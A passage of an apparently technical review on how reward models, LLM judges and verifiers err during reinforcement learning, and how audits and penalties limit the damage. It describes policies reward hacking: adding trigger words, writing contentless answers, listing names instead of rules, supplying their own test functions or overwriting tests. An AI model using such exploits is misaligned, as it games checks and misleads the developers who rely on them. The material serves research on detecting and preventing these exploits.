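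A reward model that passes the test may still have the defect. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2's confidence fell on average under all ten changes, with effect sizes of up to 0.19, but none of the drops was significant. With 100 pairs and a 5% significance level, the test would miss a true effect size of 0.1 about three times in four. An auditor who wants to claim that the effect is smaller than 0.1 needs a 95% upper bound below 0.1, which takes about 270 pairs even if the sample shows no average loss.

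The test would miss some faults at any sample size. Large losses on some pairs can cancel gains on others. A reward model that gives every answer the same score has a confidence of 0.5 before and after any change, so it passes perfectly. The test also covers only ten changes, and a policy might discover others during training.

Zang and colleagues also checked whether their measure predicts training results. For each of five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, they trained one policy on clean data and one on altered data, and GPT-5 compared the two policies' answers. The higher the reward model's risk, the worse the policy trained on altered data did against its clean counterpart, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing reward models from the two extremes tends to inflate a correlation, and the audit and the training used the same kinds of change on the same chat data. The comparison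 measures how much these changes damage a policy, so a policy that is equally bad with and without them would look robust.

### Using a reward model to find its own errors

A fixed list of changes finds only the faults its designers thought of. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, which uses the reward model's own scores to guide the search for faults.

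REFORM searches for good answers that the reward model scores too low. It starts with a policy trained to give preferred answers. At each step, it takes the policy's most likely next words or word fragments and favours the one that lowers the reward model's score the most. The finished answer should still be good, because every candidate comes from that policy. To find bad answers with high scores, REFORM uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and favours candidates with higher scores.

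REFORM applies the search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, the ones the reward model separates most confidently. It keeps a new answer only if the reward model ranks it incorrectly against the original pair. Pathmanathan and Huang then add the corrected pairs to the data and train a new reward model from scratch. This increased one dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harm from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs.

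When answers contained padding, capital letters, repetition or misspelled harmful words, the new models lost less accuracy on average than ordinary reward models, although capital letters caused a slightly larger drop. On unaltered pairs, the new models were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones, scoring 62.7% instead of 63.3% on one dataset and 67.0% instead of 68.8% on another. With 512 test pairs in each dataset, those differences are about three and nine more mistakes, which could be chance. Policies trained with the new reward models were about as fluent as before and slightly less harmful, according to the language model Gemini.

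Bad answers with high scores matter most for reward hacking, and REFORM had no clear advantage in finding them. Random edits and prompts to another language model also found such answers. REFORM was better at finding good answers with low scores, where the simpler methods mostly failed. The labels are also uncertain, because Pathmanathan and Huang assume that a well-behaved policy's answer stays good while the search pushes its score down. They checked a sample with two language models but trained on the answers without human labels because of the cost. They do not claim to find every fault, and the search gives examples without explaining them.

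### Process reward models under attack

Process reward models score reasoning step by step, which might seem to make them harder to fool. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two families. The Skywork models estimate after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the last estimate serves as the reward. The Qwen model looks for the first error, so its reward is the lowest score of any step.

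The researchers began with controlled edits to mathematical solutions. The table gives the average change in reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Skywork, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Same reasoning, rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question replaced by an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
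| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Only the first edit should leave the reward unchanged. The Qwen model gave almost the same reward with no question, even though the input then lacked the problem the solution was meant to solve. These averages suggest that Qwen is better than Skywork at detecting an unrelated question, contrary to the paper's discussion.

Tiwari and colleagues then searched for strings of 100 tokens (words or word fragments) that raise the reward of flawed solutions. For the small Skywork model, one string raised the average reward on eight new solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's reward barely changed, and the Qwen model's fell slightly, so an audit that ended with this test would have approved the Qwen model.

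Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The researchers trained a small policy with GRPO on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. With the Qwen model, the reward reached its maximum within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy learned to write a single introductory sentence and no mathematics, so there were no errors for the reward model to detect. With the small Skywork model, the policy wrote elaborate but faulty solutions. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%.

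To find out what the Skywork model was rewarding, the researchers had the trained policy's answers to new problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the untrained policy's answers, 0.641 for the trained policy's answers, and 0.472 for the rephrased answers. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gained in training, or 43%.

The paper attributes 43% of the gain to style and the rest to content. Almost all the answers were wrong, however, so correct answers can explain little of the rest. The 43% is better described as the part of the gain that depended on exact wording. The problems were also very hard for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the paper reports no run with correct rewards for comparison. A policy that can seldom get reward by solving the problems has more to gain from a shortcut, so easier problems might have given a less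 extreme result.

### Judges that approve answers with no content

Judges have a similar weakness. Gupta and Joshi report that judges can accept answers that contain only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, even when they have the reference answer. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted such answers 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. The highest single rate was 95.1%. Larger judges did not reliably accept fewer of these answers.

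Another study in their review searched each judge's own likely outputs for short strings that would flip its verdict. The search produced false-positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. These rates are an upper limit. More realistic strings added to wrong answers succeeded 27.5% to 58% of the time against Llama-based judges and at most 23% of the time against Qwen- or Gemma-based ones.

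Retraining judges repaired the known cases. One team trained a judge on truncated answers labelled as wrong, which cut the false-positive rate on contentless answers to 0.1%, but did not test the judge as a source of reward. Another fine-tuned a judge on the strings from its search and then used it in GRPO training. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge on two datasets. But a new search against the repaired judges found other strings with false-positive rates of 8.75% to 31%.

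Verifiers also make errors on ordinary wrong answers. On a set of mathematics problems, one language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, which gives J = 0.50. When a judge has no reference answer, its accuracy also depends on which model wrote the answer. One such judge rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are more plausible. A judge tested on the starting policy could therefore accept a much larger share of wrong answers as the policy improves, although Gupta and Joshi found no study that measured this directly during training.

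### Why nine judges carry about two votes

Adding more judges can reduce errors if the judges' mistakes are independent. For example, if nine such judges were each right two-thirds of the time, their majority vote would be right far more often than any one of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine language models from seven developers. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people.

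The mistakes were far from independent. Kohli measured how strongly each pair of judges tended to err on the same items, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. The average was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges this is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Five judges already give 1.95, and at this correlation adding more judges could never raise the value above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

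The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, while a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates predicted about 94%. The best single judge reached 71.8% and the average judge 67.5%, so a panel is still better than a judge picked at random. Identifying the best judge requires labels. In three further tests, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

Unanimous agreement was also weaker evidence of a correct label than it appears. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 items, and that label was wrong for 29 of them (9.1%). If the judges had made errors independently, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

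Some of these shared errors may come from ambiguous sentences that the models read reasonably but differently from most people. Ambiguity cannot explain all of them, because the effective number of votes was only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed. It was 1.99 on preference pairs from the original RewardBench. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2 because some of its labels come from agreement between language models, including relatives of the judges under test. The same caution applies to the audits of code and answer checkers that accepted a verdict when two models agreed, since two judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth only 1.44 votes.

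Choosing judges from different developers helped little. Models from the same developer had only slightly more similar errors than models from different ones, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by a statistical estimate of its errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

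Gupta and Joshi mention another weighting method, designed for judges with shared biases, that beat majority voting on most benchmarks and blocked two contentless answers. Neither study tested its panels as a source of reward. Shared errors could do more harm in that role, since a policy that learns to fool one judge may also fool most of the others.

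## Training experiments with known verifier errors

An audit can find an error in a verifier without showing whether the error would harm a policy trained with that verifier. To find out, researchers take a task with a grader they trust, corrupt the grader's verdicts in a known way, and train a policy on the corrupted verdicts. They then use the original, uncorrupted grader to measure what the policy learned.

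### When errors slow learning and when they reverse it

Rad and colleagues worked out what random errors should do. Take a single problem and let p be the probability that the policy answers it wrongly. Under GRPO, the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

J ÷ √(a × (1 − a))

where a is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. In the simplest version of the model, p changes at a rate of

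−(learning rate) × p² × (1 − p)² × J ÷ √(a × (1 − a))

J is the only factor in the rate that can be negative, so its sign determines whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. They become rarer when J is positive, show no systematic change when it is zero, and spread until they dominate when it is negative. The rate is also zero when p = 1, so no verifier can help with a problem the policy never solves.

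Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so J = 0.7. If the policy solves a problem half the time, the verifier accepts 55% of its answers, and the standard deviation of the reward is 0.497. A correct answer then has an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.55) ÷ 0.497, or +0.70, and a wrong one −0.70. With an error-free verifier, these would be +1 and −1, so learning is about 70% as fast as it would be without errors. On a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time, the gap between the two advantages is 1.58 instead of 3.33, so learning is only 47% as fast. Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed therefore understates the delay on hard problems.

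The experiment tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,200 Python problems and randomly flipping the verifier's verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. The table gives averages over five runs.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
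| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results match the theory in direction but not in size. A J of −0.1 should move the policy more slowly than a J of 0.3, but performance fell 12.6 points at −0.1, about four times the larger gain at 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing policies may have written answers over the length limit that scored zero, which would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

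In the paper's theory, verifier noise changes how fast the policy learns but not the accuracy it eventually reaches, as long as J is positive. The runs did not test this, because they stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy ones still behind. The theory gives a different result when training penalizes drift from a reference model. The policy then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a lower J permanently leaves it with more wrong answers.

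### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Rad and colleagues assumed in their model that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance. Egashira and colleagues dropped that assumption in their experiments on adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers. They trained two models for 500 steps per run, with a different error planted in the verifier each time. The table gives accuracy on new problems.

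| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
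| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, but a delay can lower final performance when training has a fixed length, as it did in OLMo's 13.5-point loss. Avoidable false negatives did little harm because the policies learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and still learned the arithmetic.

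Policies rewarded for the trigger word "Certainly" put it at the start of a mostly sound solution. Their accuracy stopped improving early because nearly every answer earned the reward. Policies rewarded for the trigger word "python" wrote something that looked like code, followed by an invented output, and their arithmetic got much worse.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with *conditional advantage*, the average advantage of the answers that contain the trigger, calculated with the trusted grader. A positive value means answers with the trigger tend to be better than the others. They trained 51 more policies, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the results show how conditional advantage interacts with the phrase's initial frequency.

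| Phrase the verifier accepts | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but one was more common. It spread until the policy repeated its instructions instead of answering, while the rarer phrase disappeared before doing damage. An auditor with labels for the starting policy's answers could measure a phrase's frequency and conditional advantage before training, but only for triggers the auditor already suspects.

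In another test, ranking verifiers by error rate alone would have given the wrong order. The researchers halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, so that it accepted only those above the true value, or only those below it. This verifier made strictly fewer mistakes than the original, but training with it produced worse policies, especially with OLMo, presumably because one-sided errors push every estimate in the same direction.

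Whether the flaw did harm also depended on the policy and on how consistently the verifier made the error. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" in training, so the same flaw did it no harm. When the verifier accepted "python" answers only half the time, the policy did not exploit the flaw and learned almost normally. The main patterns held across three random seeds, and a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

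### Periodic access to a trusted grader

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the flawed verifier with the trusted grader at regular intervals. For errors that had stalled learning, such as the one triggered by "Certainly", using the trusted grader on one step in ten let the model learn, but with a delay. For "python", one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and they had to use the trusted grader on every second step to prevent it.

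In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, so the flawed verifier accepted every answer. Equal rewards give zero advantage, so the policy learned nothing from the steps the flawed verifier scored, and all the useful learning came from the trusted steps. The flawed verifier's false-positive rate therefore rose to nearly 100% even as the policy improved.

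This remedy is practical only if the trusted grader is cheap to run. In a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, using it at one step in ten would require about 530,000 verdicts, and using it at every second step would require about 2.7 million.

### Why the optimistic and pessimistic studies disagree

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, each with three tests. In their main experiment, they inverted the test results for every answer in some groups of answers. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 reached without errors, and at 30% it was about two points lower. The evidence for such small losses is weak, because there were only 90 validation problems and the 95% interval at 20% includes losses of up to 2.9 points.

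Inverting the rewards for a whole group of answers reverses every advantage in the group. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average advantage keeps its direction and 60% of its size. The researchers also chose which groups to invert anew each time a problem came up, so no wrong answer could earn rewards consistently. Flipping the rewards for individual answers was more harmful, because it changes which answers in a group look best. At a 10% error rate, the best score was 0.864 with individual flips, 0.891 with whole-group inversions and 0.900 without errors, although only two runs tested individual flips.

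Lv and colleagues (2025) reported even greater tolerance. According to Gupta and Joshi, when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% without flips. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%. J is 0.4 at that rate, and the theory predicts only slower learning.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the effect of wrong answer keys. They started with a dataset from Shao and colleagues (2025), who had reported that a model trained only on wrong keys came within 5% of one trained on correct keys. The wrong keys were meant to be Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own incorrect answers, but Zhu and Kang checked 20 of them and found that 8 were correct. After a fuller check with language models, an answer checker and manual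 samples, they removed 16.4% of the data.

With the remaining 12,769 problems, a model trained on wrong keys scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys. It did no better than a model rewarded for any answer in the right format. Averaged over the benchmarks, the loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from about 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. The word "destructive" therefore fits the extreme case better than the modest error rates typical of many answer keys. Five modified training algorithms, including one given the true error rate, did not make up for the errors when half the keys were wrong.

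Calculating J separately for each question explains most of the disagreement. Under Plesner and colleagues' 20% inversions, every question has J = 0.6, so training pushes towards correct answers on all of them. If a question instead has a wrong key that matches a quarter of the policy's wrong answers, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts 25% of the wrong ones, so J is 1 − 0.25 − 1, or −0.25. If one question in ten is like this and the verifier makes no other errors, the average J is still 0.875, even though training rewards the policy's common mistakes on those questions. In Zhu and Kang's runs, the average reward was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with correct ones, because the model already tended to give those answers.

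They also tested errors that people had made, by correcting 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

Gupta and Joshi conclude more broadly in their review that the kind of error a verifier makes affects training more than how often it makes errors. Errors that the policy cannot exploit, including random ones, usually delay learning or reduce accuracy somewhat, but exploitable false positives can stop progress or destroy accuracy. For a given kind of error, higher rates do more damage.

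Errors made by language-model judges are less predictable than errors planted deliberately. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with judges that predicted whether the code would pass. A policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct results they saw, so their low false-negative rates did not indicate which would train the better policy. Plesner and colleagues did only one run per judge.

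### Leaky tests that did little harm

Rajan's audit of coding tasks left open whether repairing weak tests would produce better models. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this in a preregistered experiment, with the main hypotheses and analysis fixed before the results existed. Zhang trained two groups of policies on the same 250 Python tasks, rewarding one group using the original tests (about three per task) and the other using a separate set (about 105 per task). Each group had five runs of 400 steps, starting from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

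The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new tasks the two groups differed by only 0.20 points. The upper confidence bound on the harm was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. But training had improved the models by less than three points, so even a useless reward could not have lowered their scores by much more than three points.

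The repaired tests were also imperfect. Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only 47.6% were clearly wrong (95% interval: 36% to 61%). Most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests, such as invalid inputs. The experiment therefore compared two imperfect verifiers, which makes a small difference less surprising.

The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow during training. On the task with the largest persistent leak, all 55 confirmed wrong programs differed from one another, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors rather than teaching the policy a trick. Runs of 800 steps with two other models also showed no growth, although for one of those models the test could easily have missed an increase.

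A small audit before training predicted where the errors would occur. Zhang drew 16 answers per task from the untrained model and recorded how often answers that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. On tasks where this happened, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half of these errors.

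### A shortcut that works on every problem

The outcome was different for the train puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026). A policy sees descriptions of trains and must find a rule for which ones go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The policy instead lists the eastbound trains, which also passes the original verifier.

To detect answers that list names instead of stating a rule, the researchers rename every train and car and test the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names fails. The researchers ran two training experiments with the same starting model and different verifiers. With the original verifier, a gap opened between the reward and the score on the renamed puzzles, which Gupta and Joshi say began at about step 250 of 500. When the verifier included the renaming test, the gap stayed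 near zero.

Listing the names works on every puzzle, whereas a leaky Python test accepts particular wrong programs for one task. That probably explains why the puzzle flaw became more harmful during training and Zhang's did not. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the policies that learned to fool a fine-tuned checker with gibberish had also found an answer that worked on many problems. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhao and colleagues trained a policy with a judge that accepts stock opening phrases, 94% of the policy's answers became the words "Thought Process:".

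Helff and colleagues found the same shortcut in finished models. GPT-5 and Olmo 3 models, which were trained with RLVR, sometimes listed names, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. GPT-5-mini took the shortcut 0 times at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at the highest. These models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so the two training runs are better evidence of the cause. All the evidence comes from one family of puzzles.

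### Random rewards that improved benchmark scores

Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The theory predicts that a model learns nothing from random rewards, because a verifier that assigns them has J = 0. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and that the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

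One suspected cause is *contamination*, the presence of test problems in a model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. Training of any kind might help a contaminated model recall solutions it has already seen. On a benchmark without contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

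Shao and colleagues offer a different explanation. GRPO limits how much one update can change an answer's probability, and they argue that with random rewards this limit favours habits the model already has. For Qwen, one such habit is writing out mathematics as code, which often helps. Other researchers calculate that the effect is too small to explain the gains. They also report that some non-Qwen models improve, which they attribute to the strength of the starting model. The studies used different prompts, models and settings, so the dispute remains open.

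Random rewards are also different from random answer keys. When Zhu and Kang replaced the keys with random numbers, the same Qwen model ended up well below its starting accuracy.

An improved benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the verifier works. On MATH-500, random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain that correct rewards produced. An auditor who saw only the larger gain could easily credit all of it to the verifier. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparison runs with random rewards and with format-only rewards, more than one model family, and benchmarks published after the model's training data was collected. The arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues largely avoids the problem because a program generated the sums for the experiment.

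### Which models and tasks the experiments cover

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and the policies rarely had more than 32 billion parameters.

The result can depend on the model, as Llama's collapse under random flips shows. Khalifa and colleagues let policies overwrite the tests that graded them, and only two of eight models learned to do so. They then fine-tuned six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B cheated little or not at all.

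Larger models might find flaws that these policies missed, or they might solve the problems often enough to rely less on such flaws. Gupta and Joshi found no study that trained agents on long tasks while measuring the verifier's errors, so the evidence for those tasks comes only from audits.

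## Checking a sample of rewarded answers during training

Egashira and colleagues ran a trusted grader on whole training steps. When that costs too much, a developer can instead check a sample of the answers that the verifier accepted and use the resulting labels to correct the updates. These labels supply information about correctness that Moya and colleagues proved is missing from the training record.

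### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues again assume a verifier with no false negatives. Ordinary training moves the parameters along g, the gradient of the acceptance rate, which is the direction that raises that rate fastest. The audit labels give an estimate of h, the direction that raises the share of accepted errors fastest. Subtracting a multiple of h from the update makes those errors rarer, but it can also make correct answers rarer because they depend on the same parameters.

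*Projected audit correction* first removes the part of h that points along g:

update = g − λ × (h − (h·g ÷ g·g) × g)

Here λ is the strength of the correction and the raised dot is the dot product. The remaining part of h is at right angles to g, so subtracting it does not change how fast acceptance grows at that moment. Any decrease in accepted errors from the correction is therefore matched by an equal increase in correct answers.

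For example, a policy with two parameters might have g = (3, 0) and h = (2, 1). The table gives the resulting rates of change.

| Update | Accepted errors | Correct answers | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | +6 | +3 | +9 |
| Subtracting 7h without projection | −29 | −4 | −33 |
| Projected correction, λ = 1 | +5 | +4 | +9 |
| Projected correction, λ = 7 | −1 | +10 | +9 |

With λ = 1, the correction is too weak to stop errors from growing. Theorem 5.1 guarantees that errors decline and correct answers increase if the correction outweighs the push from ordinary training. It assumes that the probabilities change smoothly, that correct answers and accepted errors both keep some probability, and that the audits cover every accepted error the policy can write. If the correction also stays strong enough in proportion to the error share, the theorem gives a limit:

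error share at time t ≤ e^(−ct) × initial error share + (D ÷ 4c) × (1 − e^(−ct))

In this formula, c is the strength of the correction and D is an upper limit on the push towards errors. With c = 1, D = 0.4 and an initial error share of 50%, the upper limit on the error share is 12% at t = 3 and never falls below 10%.

The least realistic assumption is that the auditor checks every accepted answer. If the auditor instead checks each one with probability one quarter and counts each error found as four, the estimate of h is still right on average, but a single update can go in the wrong direction. The estimate is no longer right on average if some accepted answers have no chance of being audited or if the labels contain systematic errors.

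The language-model test used the digit-replacement task on which ordinary GRPO had 99.4% of its answers accepted but only 2.2% correct. The starting policy was correct 30.5% of the time. Projected audit correction raised accuracy to 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted answer and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. Auditing a quarter took about 72 labels per run instead of 293.

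The audits mattered more than the projection. Subtracting h without projecting it led to slightly higher final scores, 98.4% and 96.1%. With full auditing, however, the projected version learned faster, reaching 85.0% after five of the 20 rounds, compared with 65.6% for the unprojected version. The labels were exact because a program could compute the right answer, and each run had only 320 answers. With every accepted answer labelled, a developer could simply train on the true verdicts, but the paper reports no such run.

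### Groups with few accepted answers first

A simpler way to use an audit label is to lower the reward of an answer that fails the check. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied which answers to check and how far to lower the reward. A weak verifier graded every answer, and a strong verifier checked some of the answers the weak one had accepted. In the LeetCode programming tasks, a policy could pass the weak verifier by supplying its own test function, while the strong verifier ran the real tests. Training started from a model that already passed the weak verifier this way in about a quarter of its answers.

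Their method, *low-pass budgeted audits*, sorts each batch's groups by the number of accepted answers and checks whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest, until the budget runs out. The reason lies in GRPO's formula for the advantage. For one of k accepted answers in a group of K, with all the others rejected, the advantage is

√( (K − 1)(K − k) ÷ (K × k) )

In a group of 16 answers, the advantage of each accepted answer is 3.75 if the verifier accepts only one, 0.97 if it accepts eight, 0.25 if it accepts 15, and zero if it accepts all 16. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts therefore gets the strongest reinforcement when few others pass, and checking the accepted answers in such a group takes few labels. These groups also contained proportionally more errors. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of labels exposed an error when the researchers audited groups with few accepted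 answers, compared with 44% to 46% when they chose groups at random.

The table gives the share of answers that fooled the weak verifier in the last ten of 40 training steps. Each audited run checked about a third of accepted answers and used the same penalty. There were three runs of each audit method, but only one run without audits.

| Answers checked | Wrong answers accepted, last ten steps | Average labels per run |
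|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 0 |
| Single answers at random | 45.6–55.8% | about 2,650 |
| Whole groups at random | 36.3–51.7% | 2,575 |
| Groups with the fewest accepted answers first | 0.0–0.2% | 1,353 |

Low-pass audits needed about half as many labels because the label budget was a fraction of accepted answers, and the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers as training went on. On new problems, policies trained with these audits exploited the weak verifier in at most 0.3% of answers, compared with 49% to 62% for policies trained with random groups.

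Checking 20% of accepted answers was enough in two runs, but at 10% the late exploit rate was above 40% in both. Li and colleagues could often predict the outcome from the starting model by calculating whether the errors in a labelled sample would have a positive or negative total advantage under a given audit plan. Their predictions were right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded the prediction in advance.

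### Why the penalty must do more than cancel the reward

The natural correction, giving a detected error the same reward as any other failure, can fail to discourage the error. In the LeetCode tasks, an accepted answer earns 3.5 and a rejected one 0.5. Suppose a group has four accepted answers, all wrong, and 12 rejected ones. If the audit lowers the four rewards to 0.5, all 16 rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the update does not make the errors less likely. Errors in unchecked groups still have positive advantages.

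Li and colleagues instead reflect the reward around the failure reward:

penalized reward = 2 × failure reward − acceptance reward = 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5

The advantages of the four errors change from +1.68 to −1.68, and those of the rejected answers change from −0.56 to +0.56. The researchers checked the eight groups with the fewest accepted answers at each step. The late exploit rate was 46.4% with a reward of 0.5 and 0.04% with a reward of −2.5, in one run each. A penalty of −0.25 also worked in one run, so the exact size of the penalty may matter less than whether it is below the failure reward.

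Without a penalty, even checking every accepted answer did not always stop the exploits. In three runs that gave each detected error the ordinary failure reward, the late exploit rates were 1.4%, 8.4% and 21.1%. The policies sometimes supplied their own test function alongside a correct solution and still earned the full reward, which reinforced this behavior. With the reflected penalty, the late exploit rate was zero in all three runs, and at most 0.12% of answers contained such a function.

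The second environment, Countdown-Code, is a number puzzle in which the policy can change the target to match its own answer. Low-pass audits worked there too, with a late exploit rate of 0.08% compared with 50.1% for random groups. Projected audit correction did badly. The original version collapsed the policy within one step, but that run trained all of the model's parameters, whereas Moya and colleagues had trained only a small set of added ones. When Li and colleagues adapted the projection to their optimizer, the exploit rate was 64.8%, compared with 15.2% without projection. They point out that the method leaves the weak verifier's reward in place, so every step still reinforces the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. These were single runs, and the theorem does not cover the adapted version, but the results are a reason not to rely on the small digit test.

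All the runs lasted only 40 steps, with models of three or four billion parameters, and one result suggests this may be too short. At a 10% budget, a penalty of −11.5 reduced the exploit rate to 2.0% by steps 16 to 20. The rate then climbed to 10.2% by the end of the run, and to 44.9% within ten more steps when training was continued.

### Frequent small penalties against rare large ones

If each check is expensive, a developer might check less often and penalize more heavily. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on a small reward model's scores and used the average score from two larger reward models as the trusted score. An audited answer received the trusted score instead, minus a penalty if the small model had overrated it by more than a set tolerance.

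The audit probability times the size of the fine was the same in every main condition. For example, an answer overrated by 0.5 beyond the tolerance would face either a 2% chance of a fine of 25 or a 20% chance of a fine of 2.5. The expected fine is 0.5 either way, so the economist Gary Becker's model of crime predicts equal deterrence. Separate language-model judges compared each trained policy's answers with those of the starting policy.

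| Answers audited | Fine per unit of overrating | Win rate over the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| 5% | No fine | 68.0% |
| All | No fine | 75.7% |

Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones. The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit probability, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.5. Almost all of the improvement came between audit probabilities of 2% and 5%. The half-point gain from 5% to 20% is smaller than the variation between runs.

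Frequent audits also put more trusted scores into training, which could improve the policy even without any deterrence. The condition without fines suggests that these scores account for about a third of the gain at 5%. The researchers did not run the same comparison at 20%, where the scores would presumably have a larger effect.

Rare penalties also make training erratic. At a 2% checking rate, the lowest advantage was −28.7, compared with −7.5 at 20%, so a few penalized answers dominated each update. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would prevent such extreme advantages, because it keeps them between −3.75 and 3.75 in a group of 16. But it also limits the effect of larger penalties, which fits the temporary effect of the −11.5 penalty in LeetCode.

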